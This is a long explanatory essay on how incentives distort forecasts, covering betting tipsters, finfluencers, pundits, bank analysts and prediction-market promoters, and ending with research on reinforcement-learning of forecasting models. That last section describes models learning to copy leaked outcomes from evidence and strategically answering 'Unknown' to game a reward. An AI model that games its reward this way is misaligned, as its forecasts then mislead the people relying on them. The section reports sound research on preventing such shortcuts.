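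Followers' own experience can mislead them too. Houghton and Moss simulated followers who bet equal stakes on a random selection of the advertised bets. After 14 bets, 30% of them had made a profit, and after 140 bets, 19% had. A losing tipster can therefore keep many satisfied customers for a while, especially if the disappointed ones leave without complaining.

### How good are the tips?

Someone who staked the same amount on every bet the affiliates advertised would have lost 12.5% of the money, compared with 20.5% on the bets the bookmakers advertised themselves. So there is no evidence here that affiliates were picking losers. But the comparison is weak, because each group advertised fewer than 2,000 bets, at typical odds of about 5 to 1, and one extra winner at 100 to 1 would have changed a group's result by more than 5 percentage points.

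Bettors may still trust a tip more than an advertisement for the same bet. *Comparing football bettors' response to social media marketing differing in bet complexity* (Houghton and Moss, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which regular football bettors saw 30 invented tweets, covering 15 bets that each appeared once from a bookmaker and once from an affiliate. When the bet was on who would score first, the 100 people in the analysis were more confident in the affiliate's version and more likely to say they would bet. The source made no clear difference for bets on the match result, or for bets on both the first scorer and the final score. It also didn't affect how much people said they would stake. The affiliate versions could include statistics supporting the tip, as real ones do, so people may have been responding to the supporting argument rather than to who posted the tweet.

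Unpaid tips can contain real information. In *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, Brown and Reade (2018) studied Oddsportal, a website that ranks amateur tipsters by the return their tips would have earned but gives no prizes. They collected 1.79 million tips from 4,995 members chosen at random, which avoids the problem of the perfect account. To keep their observations independent, they analysed only bets on the first-listed outcome, such as a home win.

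| Bets | Number | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 310,127 | −2.28% |
| Backed by a majority of tipsters | 142,875 | 0.01% |
| Backed by a majority, with more than one tip | 68,339 | 1.32% |
| Backed by a majority of the more experienced tipsters | 74,013 | 0.82% |
| Backed by a majority of the previously more successful tipsters | 74,028 | 1.12% |

The 1.32% return is about three and a half times its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain it. Followers gained nothing by listening only to tipsters with better past returns, which suggests the information came from pooling many opinions. Under a 30% share, an affiliate whose followers did this well would lose 4p per £10 staked.

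The pooled tips are useful mainly when combined with the odds. *Information and predictability* (Reade, 2014), an earlier study of English football, found that tips from the same website forecast worse on their own than bookmakers or betting exchanges. Brown and Reade suggest that the ranking may improve the crowd's forecasts, much as exaggeration in contests can improve a simple average of forecasts. Brown and Reade's study can't show how affiliate payments would affect these tipsters, but it does show that tipsters can know something the odds have missed.

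### Why do bad financial advisers keep their audiences?

In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2025) studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network where investors post opinions about stocks and follow one another. They counted anyone who posted opinions, instead of only reading them, as an influencer. For each person, they measured how the stocks they praised or criticized performed over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for broad market movements. A rise after praise counted as a gain, as did a fall after criticism.

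With so many people posting, some will do very well or very badly by luck. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore estimated which mix of skill levels, combined with luck, best explains the spread of results. They put 28% of influencers in a skilled group, whose advice beat the market by up to 2.6% a month. Another 17% had no skill, and the remaining 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that following their advice lost 2.3% a month relative to the market. These estimates describe the whole population. Individuals are much harder to classify, and fewer than 3% were unambiguously skilled.

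An antiskilled adviser's advice is still informative, because a reader can do the opposite, just as a buyer can learn to read the weather forecaster's "70%" as 40%. But readers would need to keep records to do this, and they evidently don't use them much, because skilled influencers had fewer followers than unskilled or antiskilled ones. The follower counts date from February 2018, after the analysed posts, so readers still hadn't corrected for skill by then.

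Kakhbod and colleagues explain this by engagement, meaning how much an influencer posts and how much attention the posts attract. Influencers who posted more, or more positively, were less likely to be skilled. Antiskilled influencers tended to praise stocks that had just risen, and posted most actively around price peaks. Skilled ones were more neutral and often disagreed with the news and the crowd. Kakhbod and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to follow those who invest as they do. If a platform promotes whatever holds attention, it will give a larger audience to influencers who post often and positively, even though they are less likely to be skilled.

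The study measured followers, not income, and many of these people probably earned nothing from posting. It is therefore better evidence about which advisers an audience chooses than about whether advisers change their forecasts to please that audience.

Audiences seem to choose better when they can see a complete record. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied a Nordic platform that automatically publishes its users' trades and keeps them visible even after a user leaves, so nobody can hide their losses. Users with better past performance had more followers, though frequent traders were also more popular. Past performance can still be luck, and the two platforms differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of disclosure. Influencers who later disclosed a relationship with the company behind the platform traded more and held more of the brokerage's own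 products, but didn't earn better returns for the risk they took.

### Pundits and weather presenters

Political pundits are harder to check than stock pickers because they often avoid stating probabilities or dates. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for specified outcomes. He collected more than 80,000 estimates over about two decades. Simple extrapolation from past trends did better than the experts. The experts most in demand from the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

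The experts gave these probabilities to a researcher, not a television audience, so showmanship can't fully explain the overconfidence. Tetlock's explanation relies more on selection. Experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, but they gave simpler and more dramatic interviews. Fame may also have made some experts more confident, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

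A pundit can profit from an unlikely prediction if the audience remembers hits and forgets misses. Suppose she thinks a market crash has a 10% chance of happening this year. If predicting one would earn her $200,000 in books and speeches when she is right, and cost her $5,000 in lost bookings when she is wrong, the prediction is worth $15,500 to her on average. She could make it every year. (Analysts who work for banks have employers and clients to think about as well.)

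Weather presenters have a reason to distort their forecasts even though their audience checks them daily. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim compared 14 months of the American channel's forecasts with the weather at 42 places. Forecasts for the next few days were fairly well calibrated overall, but the channel overstated small chances of rain. According to Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time.

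Silver's explanation is that viewers blame the forecaster when rain spoils a day that was supposed to be dry, but don't complain about unexpected sunshine. This is like penalizing errors more heavily on wet days. If errors on wet days count 4.75 times as much as errors on dry ones, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5% does best under the Brier score by reporting 20%. With an ordinary Brier payment at $100 per point, reporting 20% instead of 5% would cost her only $2.25 on average, so a modest fear of complaints could outweigh the loss.

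The exaggerated forecast may help some viewers by persuading them to take an umbrella. But a farmer or builder who needs the actual probability gets the wrong number. The channel could serve both groups by saying that the chance of rain is 5% and that taking an umbrella is still sensible.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Silver also reports that the Weather Channel long avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it would look indecisive, and rounded to 40% or 60% instead. The channel assumed that audiences want more certainty than the forecaster has. If they do, honest forecasters will lose viewers to people who exaggerate their certainty.

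Gaertig and Simmons tested that assumption in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In eleven experiments with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", as earlier research had found. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a probability or a range, or for saying one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

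The experiments distinguish a confident manner from certainty about the outcome. An adviser who says "I've studied this carefully, and the chance is 70%" sounds more confident and makes a better impression than one who says "I don't really know, maybe 70%", though both admit a 30% chance of being wrong. On this evidence, the Weather Channel could probably have said 50% without losing its viewers' respect. The distinction also matters for language models trained on people's approval, because they could learn either a confident manner or false certainty.

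These results are evidence against the idea that audiences simply demand exaggeration, but they don't contradict the StockTwits findings. Participants in the experiments were comparing advice on a forecast they had to make. Someone scrolling through a social network may be looking for entertainment, encouragement or company, and will see the people who post most often. An honest forecaster may do well in a direct comparison with an exaggerator but never get one, because fewer people come across her.

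### Promoters of prediction markets

Prediction markets now pay online promoters much as bookmakers do. On these markets, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents amounts to a forecast of about 40%. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, while promoters are paid for bringing in an audience, and their pay need not depend on whether what they say is true.

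In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Polymarket, one of the two largest such markets in the United States, had paid people to make videos of invented winnings. According to *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (CBS News, 2026), the newspaper examined more than 1,100 TikTok videos from ten creators, which falsely showed customers winning a total of $1.9 million. Most of the videos showed fake trades on dummy websites. This is an easier way to produce a false record than opening 1,024 accounts, because nobody has to make a prediction. Polymarket said it was auditing its promotional content.

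Two senators asked the US derivatives regulator to investigate Polymarket's marketing (MediaPost, *Senators Urge Feds To Investigate Polymarket's Marketing*, 2026). In August, New York's city council began its own inquiry into the marketing of four prediction markets, including Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi (CBS News, *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*, 2026). Meanwhile, the trade publication iGB Affiliate reports that Kalshi is seeking affiliates and that two large betting affiliate companies have added its promotional codes to their sports sites (*affiliates navigating the rise of prediction markets*).

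Reade explains that a prediction market, unlike a bookmaker, earns a commission instead of taking the other side of its customers' bets. It therefore gains less when they lose. A promoter whose pay depended on those commissions would benefit from more trading whoever won, so they would still be rewarded for exciting tips, though no longer directly for bad ones.

Promoters could also make money by trading before they post. Suppose a promoter buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents and then tells a large audience that the event is likely. If followers push the price to 45 cents, the promoter can sell for a $500 profit before anyone knows whether the event will happen. In an August letter to both companies, Senators Padilla and Warner wrote that paid influencers had used market odds to support false claims of fraud in California's elections (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026). They asked how much the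 companies pay promoters and whether promoters may bet in the markets they promote.

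## What do banks reward in analysts and economists?

A stock analyst at a large bank forecasts what each company she follows will earn per share, and the company later reports the actual figure. The bank could easily pay her by a scoring rule, but it earns almost nothing from the forecasts. It earns its money from fund managers, who invest other people's savings, and from companies that hire it for deals.

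Fund managers have traditionally paid for research through the commissions on their trades. If a fund pays a bank 4 cents a share for trades that would cost 1 cent a share on their own, the other 3 cents pay for research and related services. A fund that trades 10 million shares a year at that rate pays $300,000 for them. Many funds hold a "broker vote", in which staff rate the banks that helped them most, and send more trades to the banks that did well. An analyst can win votes by explaining an industry clearly, answering the phone or arranging meetings with chief executives, even if her forecasts are mediocre.

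The deal business discourages accuracy more strongly. When a company sells new shares, it pays a bank to find buyers, a service called underwriting. Companies prefer to hire a bank whose analyst speaks well of them, and the analyst's praise makes the shares easier to sell. An accurate but gloomy forecast can therefore cost the bank money.

### What predicted analysts' pay

*What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses pay records from a leading Wall Street bank from 1988 to 2005, covering about 34 analysts a year. In 2005 dollars, median pay rose from about $398,000 in 1994 to $1.15 million in 2001, then fell to $648,000 in 2005. Nearly all the change came from bonuses, which rose and fell with stock-market activity.

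The table shows which factors were associated with higher pay from 1994 to 2005, holding the other measured factors constant. The first column of results pools all analysts and years. The second compares each analyst only with their own record in other years, which removes lasting differences in talent. "All-Stars" are the winners and runners-up in *Institutional Investor* magazine's yearly poll of fund managers.

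| Difference | Extra pay, all analysts | Extra pay, same analyst over time |
|---|---|---|
| Is an All-Star | 61% | 16% |
| Is on *The Wall Street Journal*'s list of top stock-pickers | 23% | 11% |
| Covers companies that paid the bank $1 million more in underwriting fees | 7% | 6% |
| Covers companies worth twice as much in total | 13% | 5% |
| Forecasts earnings more accurately | none detected | none detected |

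The All-Star title itself seems to matter little for pay, since Groysberg and colleagues found no detectable effect from it after accounting for the number of votes an analyst received in the poll. Analysts earned 46% more in years when they got at least five votes but no title than in years when they got no votes. The researchers conclude that the poll is a proxy for broker votes, which bring the bank commissions.

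Good stock-picking, however, paid mainly when it brought publicity. A 30% return on an analyst's recommendations was associated with only 2% more pay the following year, while a place on the newspaper's list was associated with 16% more.

Most strikingly, the researchers tried five measures of forecast accuracy, each for both annual and quarterly forecasts, and none predicted pay. The bank's analysts varied in accuracy about as much as analysts elsewhere, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. The bank's research director said of forecast accuracy, "I have never tracked it", and interviews at eleven large banks suggested that few others did. At a second leading bank, in data from 1988 to 1993, pay was again linked to All-Star status, deal fees and portfolio size, but not to accuracy.

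Inaccurate analysts did seem more likely to lose their jobs. Those who moved to a lower-status firm or disappeared from the main database of forecasts had made larger errors than others covering the same stocks. The researchers call these analysts "fired", though they couldn't see who had left by choice. Analysts who already plan to leave may also stop working hard on their forecasts. If the researchers' interpretation is right, an analyst gains little by being slightly more accurate than her rivals, but risks her job if her errors are much larger than theirs.

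Analysts' own accounts mostly agree with the pay records. For *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) wrote to 3,341 analysts, received 365 completed surveys and interviewed 18 of the respondents. Asked what was very important to their pay, 72% named industry knowledge and 67% named rankings or broker votes. Only 35% named profitable stock recommendations, and 24% named accurate and timely earnings forecasts, which came last of nine choices. Respondents had no obvious reason to play down accuracy, though they may have flattered themselves in rating their knowledge and integrity highly. One analyst said that broker votes decided a quarter of the firm's bonus pool.

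Accuracy still has some indirect value. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about earnings forecasts said a very important reason to get them right was to use them in their own stock recommendations. But analysts also need companies' cooperation. One told Brown and colleagues that a company cancelled a series of investor meetings with him right after he lowered his recommendation. Funds pay for access to executives, so losing that access costs the bank revenue. Respondents thought a forecast well below everyone else's could lose them access too, but could also raise their credibility with clients. They thought a smaller bonus was among the least likely consequences.

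Companies like favourable recommendations, but they also like to announce earnings that beat the forecasts, so they don't always want high forecasts. In the survey, 24% of analysts said their research managers had pressed them to lower an earnings forecast, and 17% had felt pressure to raise one. For recommendations, 15% had felt pressure to be more negative and 24% to be more positive. The same analyst could therefore have reason to praise a stock and understate its next earnings.

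### Does optimism help an analyst's career?

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, had no pay data, so they followed analysts from job to job. Their database covered about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Each year, they classified the ten firms with the most All-Stars as high-status. They treated a move into this group as a promotion and a move out of it as a demotion.

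They ranked each analyst's accuracy against others who covered the same companies, because some companies are harder to forecast. They measured optimism as the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the other analysts' average. Both measures covered three years. The table shows how analysts at the extremes differed from others, after adjusting for experience, employer and the companies they covered. The results for optimism are also adjusted for accuracy.

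| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down in a year | Chance of moving up in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all analysts | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | 4.8 points higher | 1.4 points lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 2.5 points lower (could be chance) | 1.1 points higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 3.2 points lower | 2.5 points higher |
| Least optimistic tenth | no clear difference | no clear difference |

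Accuracy helped careers, but great optimism nearly doubled the chance of promotion. The two usually conflicted, because the average forecast was already too high and optimists tended to be less accurate. Unusual pessimism brought no clear penalty.

The pattern was stronger where a bank had more to gain from praise. Hong and Kubik looked at analysts who covered companies that their own firm had recently taken public. When an analyst covered more of these companies, poor accuracy raised her risk of demotion less and optimism reduced it more, though the statistical evidence for both effects was fairly weak.

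The technology boom of the late 1990s also raised the value of promoting stocks. Being in the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the risk of demotion by 8.1 percentage points from 1986 to 1995, but by only 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Being in the most optimistic tenth reduced the risk by about 2 points in the earlier period and about 4 in the later one, but a change that large could easily have arisen by chance.

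We can't tell from these figures whether banks turned analysts into optimists or hired people who were already optimists. An analyst who sincerely expects companies to do well reports honestly, even if her employer chose her for her optimism. Optimists may also be more persuasive or energetic, and firms may promote them for that. Groysberg and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found no change in analysts' behaviour when they moved between full-service banks. This could be because their temperament is fixed or because the banks offer the same incentives.

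Published forecasts can also be too optimistic because pessimistic analysts stay silent. Suppose ten analysts have honest estimates of a company's earnings, spread evenly from 91 cents to $1.09 a share, with an average of $1.00. If the three most pessimistic decide not to cover the company, the average published forecast rises to $1.03, even though everyone who published was honest. McNichols and O'Brien found in 1997 that analysts tend to start covering companies they view favourably.

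### Copying other forecasters

A forecaster who wants to look well informed may ignore her own evidence and repeat what others have said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how copying others' investment decisions in this way can be rational for managers who care about their reputation in the job market. The same argument applies to forecasts.

Suppose half of all economists are informed, with private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and the other half have evidence no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows which economists are informed, including the economists themselves. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the economy will grow next year. The first economist predicts growth, which reveals that her evidence points that way and raises everyone's estimate to 74%. The second economist's evidence points to a recession,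 which brings his own estimate back down to 60%.

Clients will put the chance that he is informed at 62% if the evidence they think he had turns out to have been right, and at 29% if it doesn't. He still thinks growth is more likely, with a 60% chance, so he wants them to believe that his evidence pointed to growth. If they take him at his word, he can expect them to put the chance that he is informed at 48% on average if he pretends, compared with 42% if he is honest. An economist with favourable evidence would put the chance of growth at 84%, so he should say 84% too. Clients who understand this will learn nothing from his forecast, because he would say 84% whatever his evidence.

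Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required informed people to make the same mistakes, so that when one was wrong, others usually were too. In a 2000 comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition matters only in a special case, which in the example is a starting belief of exactly 50%. The second economist's belief then returns to 50%, and he has nothing to gain from either claim unless agreeing with the first economist itself makes him look informed. With almost any other starting belief, copying can arise even if their errors are unrelated.

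Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that numerical forecasts create a similar temptation. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, but an economist has private evidence that on its own points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight and believes 3%. If she reports 3%, clients can work out that her evidence pointed to 4%, which she thinks is probably too high. She would rather they thought it pointed to 3%, so she reports 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%. This works only while clients assume she is reporting what she believes. Once they allow for the shading, she no longer gains from it in this way, and in equilibrium forecasts become vaguer instead of staying systematically too close to 2%.

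### Standing out

Other forecasters gain more from being the only one who was right. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that regular users of forecasts watch accuracy closely, while occasional users turn to whoever did best last time. In an earlier version of their model, employers pay economists partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, and everyone who predicts the exact result shares the publicity.

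Suppose 100 economists agree that next year's growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If all of them say 2%, each can expect only 0.4% of the publicity, while anyone who switches to 4% can expect 5%. If publicity is all that matters, they will keep switching until 40 say 2%, 25 each say 1% and 3%, and five each say 0% and 4%. Each can then expect 1%, and nobody gains by switching. Someone reading the published forecasts would think the economists disagreed widely, even though they all agree on the probabilities.

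The more an employer pays for accuracy, the closer its economist should stay to the average forecast. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of US growth in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Economists at banks and industrial companies tended to stay near the average, while independent forecasters, who have most to gain from publicity, tended to stray from it. Independents may also have had different models or more faith in them, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were misreporting their beliefs.

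Departing from the average forecast rarely made forecasters more accurate. Between 1977 and 1995, the average beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first half of that period and ten in the second, but none did so in both. The publicity a winner received was therefore a poor guide to future accuracy. Because firms took part voluntarily, the press also had little reason to name the worst forecasters, so a bold forecaster could win attention without risking much embarrassment.

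Copying should be more common among people who have no record yet, and who could lose their jobs over an unusual mistake. Standing out should appeal to people with secure positions, or whose clients notice successes more than failures. (A formal prize for the best forecast strengthens the second motive.)

Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) used an annual *Business Week* survey to test how forecasts change with age. As economists became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the average and became less accurate. This fits the idea that young economists copy others to protect their reputations. But economists may also grow more stubborn with age, or start their own firms and need the publicity.

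Stock analysts also seem to have a career incentive to copy each other. Hong, Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that younger analysts made less bold forecasts than older ones, and were more likely to leave the profession after bold or inaccurate forecasts. Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts' bold forecasts tend to be more accurate than those near the average, whereas Lamont's bold economists did worse. Forecasters may be bold because they have new evidence or only because they want attention.

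A forecast close to other people's doesn't prove copying, because honest forecasters who see the same evidence should agree and should also learn from each other. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that if a rival he respected was 10 cents lower, he would check his own work but not change his number just to match. In the survey, analysts rated other people's forecasts as one of the least useful inputs to their own, though few would want to admit to copying.

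Investors seem to take some copying into account. Emory Business, a publication of Emory University's business school, reports a study by Jegadeesh and Kim of recommendations on 5,714 companies from 1993 to 2005. Share prices reacted more when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when she moved towards it. Investors who discount a copied recommendation avoid being misled by it, but they still don't learn what the analyst privately knew.

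Forecasters could also exaggerate without meaning to. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* shows that individual economists revise their forecasts too much when news arrives, even though the average forecast moves too little. Either trying to stand out or sincere overconfidence in their own information could explain why individuals overreact.

### What happened when the rules changed?

Changes in regulation offer better evidence about incentives, because they changed how banks could pay analysts without first changing who the analysts were. In 2003, ten large US banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims that their deal business had corrupted their research. The settlement barred them from basing analysts' pay on deal revenue and from taking analysts to meetings to win deals, and required them to fund independent research for their customers. Industry rules had already begun to restrict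 links between research and deal business in 2002, and required banks to publish how many of their ratings were buys, holds and sells.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic recommendations then became rarer. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its stock, though they remained reluctant to criticize it. Buy recommendations became more informative, as you would expect once banks issued fewer of them, but neutral and negative ones became less informative. Analysts had less reason to flatter companies but no new reason to investigate them, and recommendations as a whole became less informative.

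A falling stock market could also have made analysts gloomier in those years. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) accounted for this by comparing banks that signed the settlement with banks that didn't. The bias towards a bank's own clients fell substantially at the banks that signed, but persisted at the others. This is good evidence that incentives caused at least part of the bias, though embarrassment over the scandal may also have reduced it at the banks that signed.

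The settlement's effects on pay and coverage are harder to separate from those of the market. Pay fell at the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied, but so did trading and deal activity, and they had too little data from after the settlement to test its effect. Banks also had reason to cut research staff when commissions fell, regardless of the rules.

In 2012 the JOBS Act, a US law meant to help smaller companies sell shares to the public, partly reversed earlier restrictions by letting analysts take a larger part in those sales. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) found that analysts' first earnings forecasts for the affected companies then became more optimistic and less accurate.

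From January 2018, European rules known as MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trades, either with their own money or from a research budget charged to their clients. Many large managers chose to pay for it themselves. In the earlier example, the fund would pay 1 cent a share for trading and be billed separately for research, which it could decline to buy.

Fund managers bought less research. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020) found that fewer bank analysts covered European companies after the change, that inaccurate analysts were more likely to leave, and that funds did more research of their own. Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should Information Be Sold Separately?*, found that the loss of coverage was concentrated among large companies, which already had many analysts, and that forecasts became more accurate. Accuracy may have risen because buyers who see a price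 demand better work, but the average would also rise if the worst forecasters left and nobody else improved. The rules didn't change the banks' deal business, so they gave analysts no direct reason to stop flattering companies that might hire the bank.

Governments later worried that investors were getting too little research, especially on small companies. In 2021, the European Union let funds combine payments for research and trading again for companies worth up to €1 billion, but few managers wanted to run two payment systems. Britain allowed combined payments for companies of any size in August 2024, and the EU adopted a similar change later that year, with national rules due by June 2026. British funds that use the option can charge research to their clients through commissions again, but they must still set a research budget and agree how to split the cost between research and trading.

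## How does reinforcement learning reward a model's forecasts?

A developer who trains a forecasting model can avoid most of the conflicts of interest that banks face. The model doesn't need to keep clients or win deals, so the developer can reward its forecasts using only a scoring rule. Several research groups have done this since 2025, using questions about real events.

### One training step

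The clearest description of the procedure comes from Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. For each question, a training step works like this:

1. The model receives the question and news articles published before a cutoff date.
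2. It writes four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The training program looks up the outcome, which a second model has already established from later news.
4. It gives each chain the log score of its probability.
5. It subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the parameters to make above-average chains more likely and below-average ones less likely.

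This way of comparing answers to the same question is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the four chains end in 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The table shows how far each chain's score is above or below the group average.

| Stated probability | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average, if such events happen 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 |
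| 60% | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| 70% | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 90% | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 |

When the event happens, the update most favours the chain that ended in a forecast of 90%, even if 70% was the better forecast. The occasional large penalties for forecasting 90% outweigh the frequent gains only over many questions. Human forecasters have the same difficulty learning from experience, but a training run can cover thousands of questions.

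The update changes the likelihood of every word in a chain, so a score for the final number can also improve the reasoning that leads to it, or reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end near the right answer. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do Your Own Research* from a model they trained to search the web. Asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, the model searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and reasoned as if that election were still to come. It gave a 20% chance, and no meeting took place. Under the reward used in training, 1 minus the Brier score, that answer earns 0.96 out of 1.

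A model that reasons badly can still often guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore trained mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, where lucky guesses are rare.

### Keeping the outcome out of the evidence

Researchers train on past events because waiting for new ones is slow, but the answers to past events are already on the internet. If the evidence includes an article from after the cutoff, a chain of reasoning that copies the answer and assigns it a 99% probability will get the highest reward. Training then favours looking for the answer in the text, which doesn't help with events that nobody has reported yet.

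The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls this feature leakage and distinguishes it from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome in its original training. Developers can prevent parametric leakage by using only events that happened after the model's release. Feature leakage is harder to prevent because publishers update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information.

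Training questions can reveal their own answers. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. After they removed the leaked answers, training on 30,000 questions made it better, and stricter filtering improved the results further with 10,000 questions.

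A question's presence in the data can also be a clue to its answer. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. It can have resolved by June only if the minister resigned. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, excluded such questions from their test by using only those originally due to close before they collected the data.

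Strict filtering can limit the evidence a model sees. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, drop pages by date and have another model check each remaining result. In the Iran example, the filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, which may be partly why it relied on such old evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet and updating the model once they have. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the current market price in place of the outcome.

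### Rewarding correct answers and stated doubt

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a simpler reward of one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", and stating doubt adds nothing to the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence, q, and subtract a Brier penalty from the point for correctness. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

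p² − (q − p)².

The second part is zero only if the stated confidence equals p. The first part grows with p, so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. The Brier penalty wouldn't work alone, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

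Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

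| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. The model rewarded only for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty between answering and stating its confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so changing the reward improved calibration much more than adding this instruction did.

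The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six tests unrelated to the HotpotQA training, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined reward.

Chandak and colleagues tried the combined reward on forecasts and found that it gave the model little reason to attempt hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence yields an average reward of 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence yields zero. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added a second point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence.

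### Results on real events

The two studies led by Turtel used ordinary yes-or-no questions. The 2025 study trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated ones, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The table compares each model with its untrained version.

| Study | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
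|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

In the 2025 study, the trained model (combining seven answers per question) beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but Polymarket's prices beat both with a score of 0.151. In the 2026 study, the trained model beat a model from the same family that was seven times its size and scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions.

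Some of these gains may come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. An average gap of 22 percentage points between forecasts and how often the events happened adds at least 0.047 to a Brier score, and the 2026 model's score improved by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions. A buyer with a long enough record could have removed much of that error by replacing each of the untrained model's forecasts with the frequency observed for similar past forecasts, though neither study tested this.

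Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. On 302 later open-ended questions, it got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model fifteen times as large, but the larger model was clearly better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training also made the small model's probabilities more consistent by most measures, although its probabilities for an event and for the event's opposite were less likely to add up to 100% than before.

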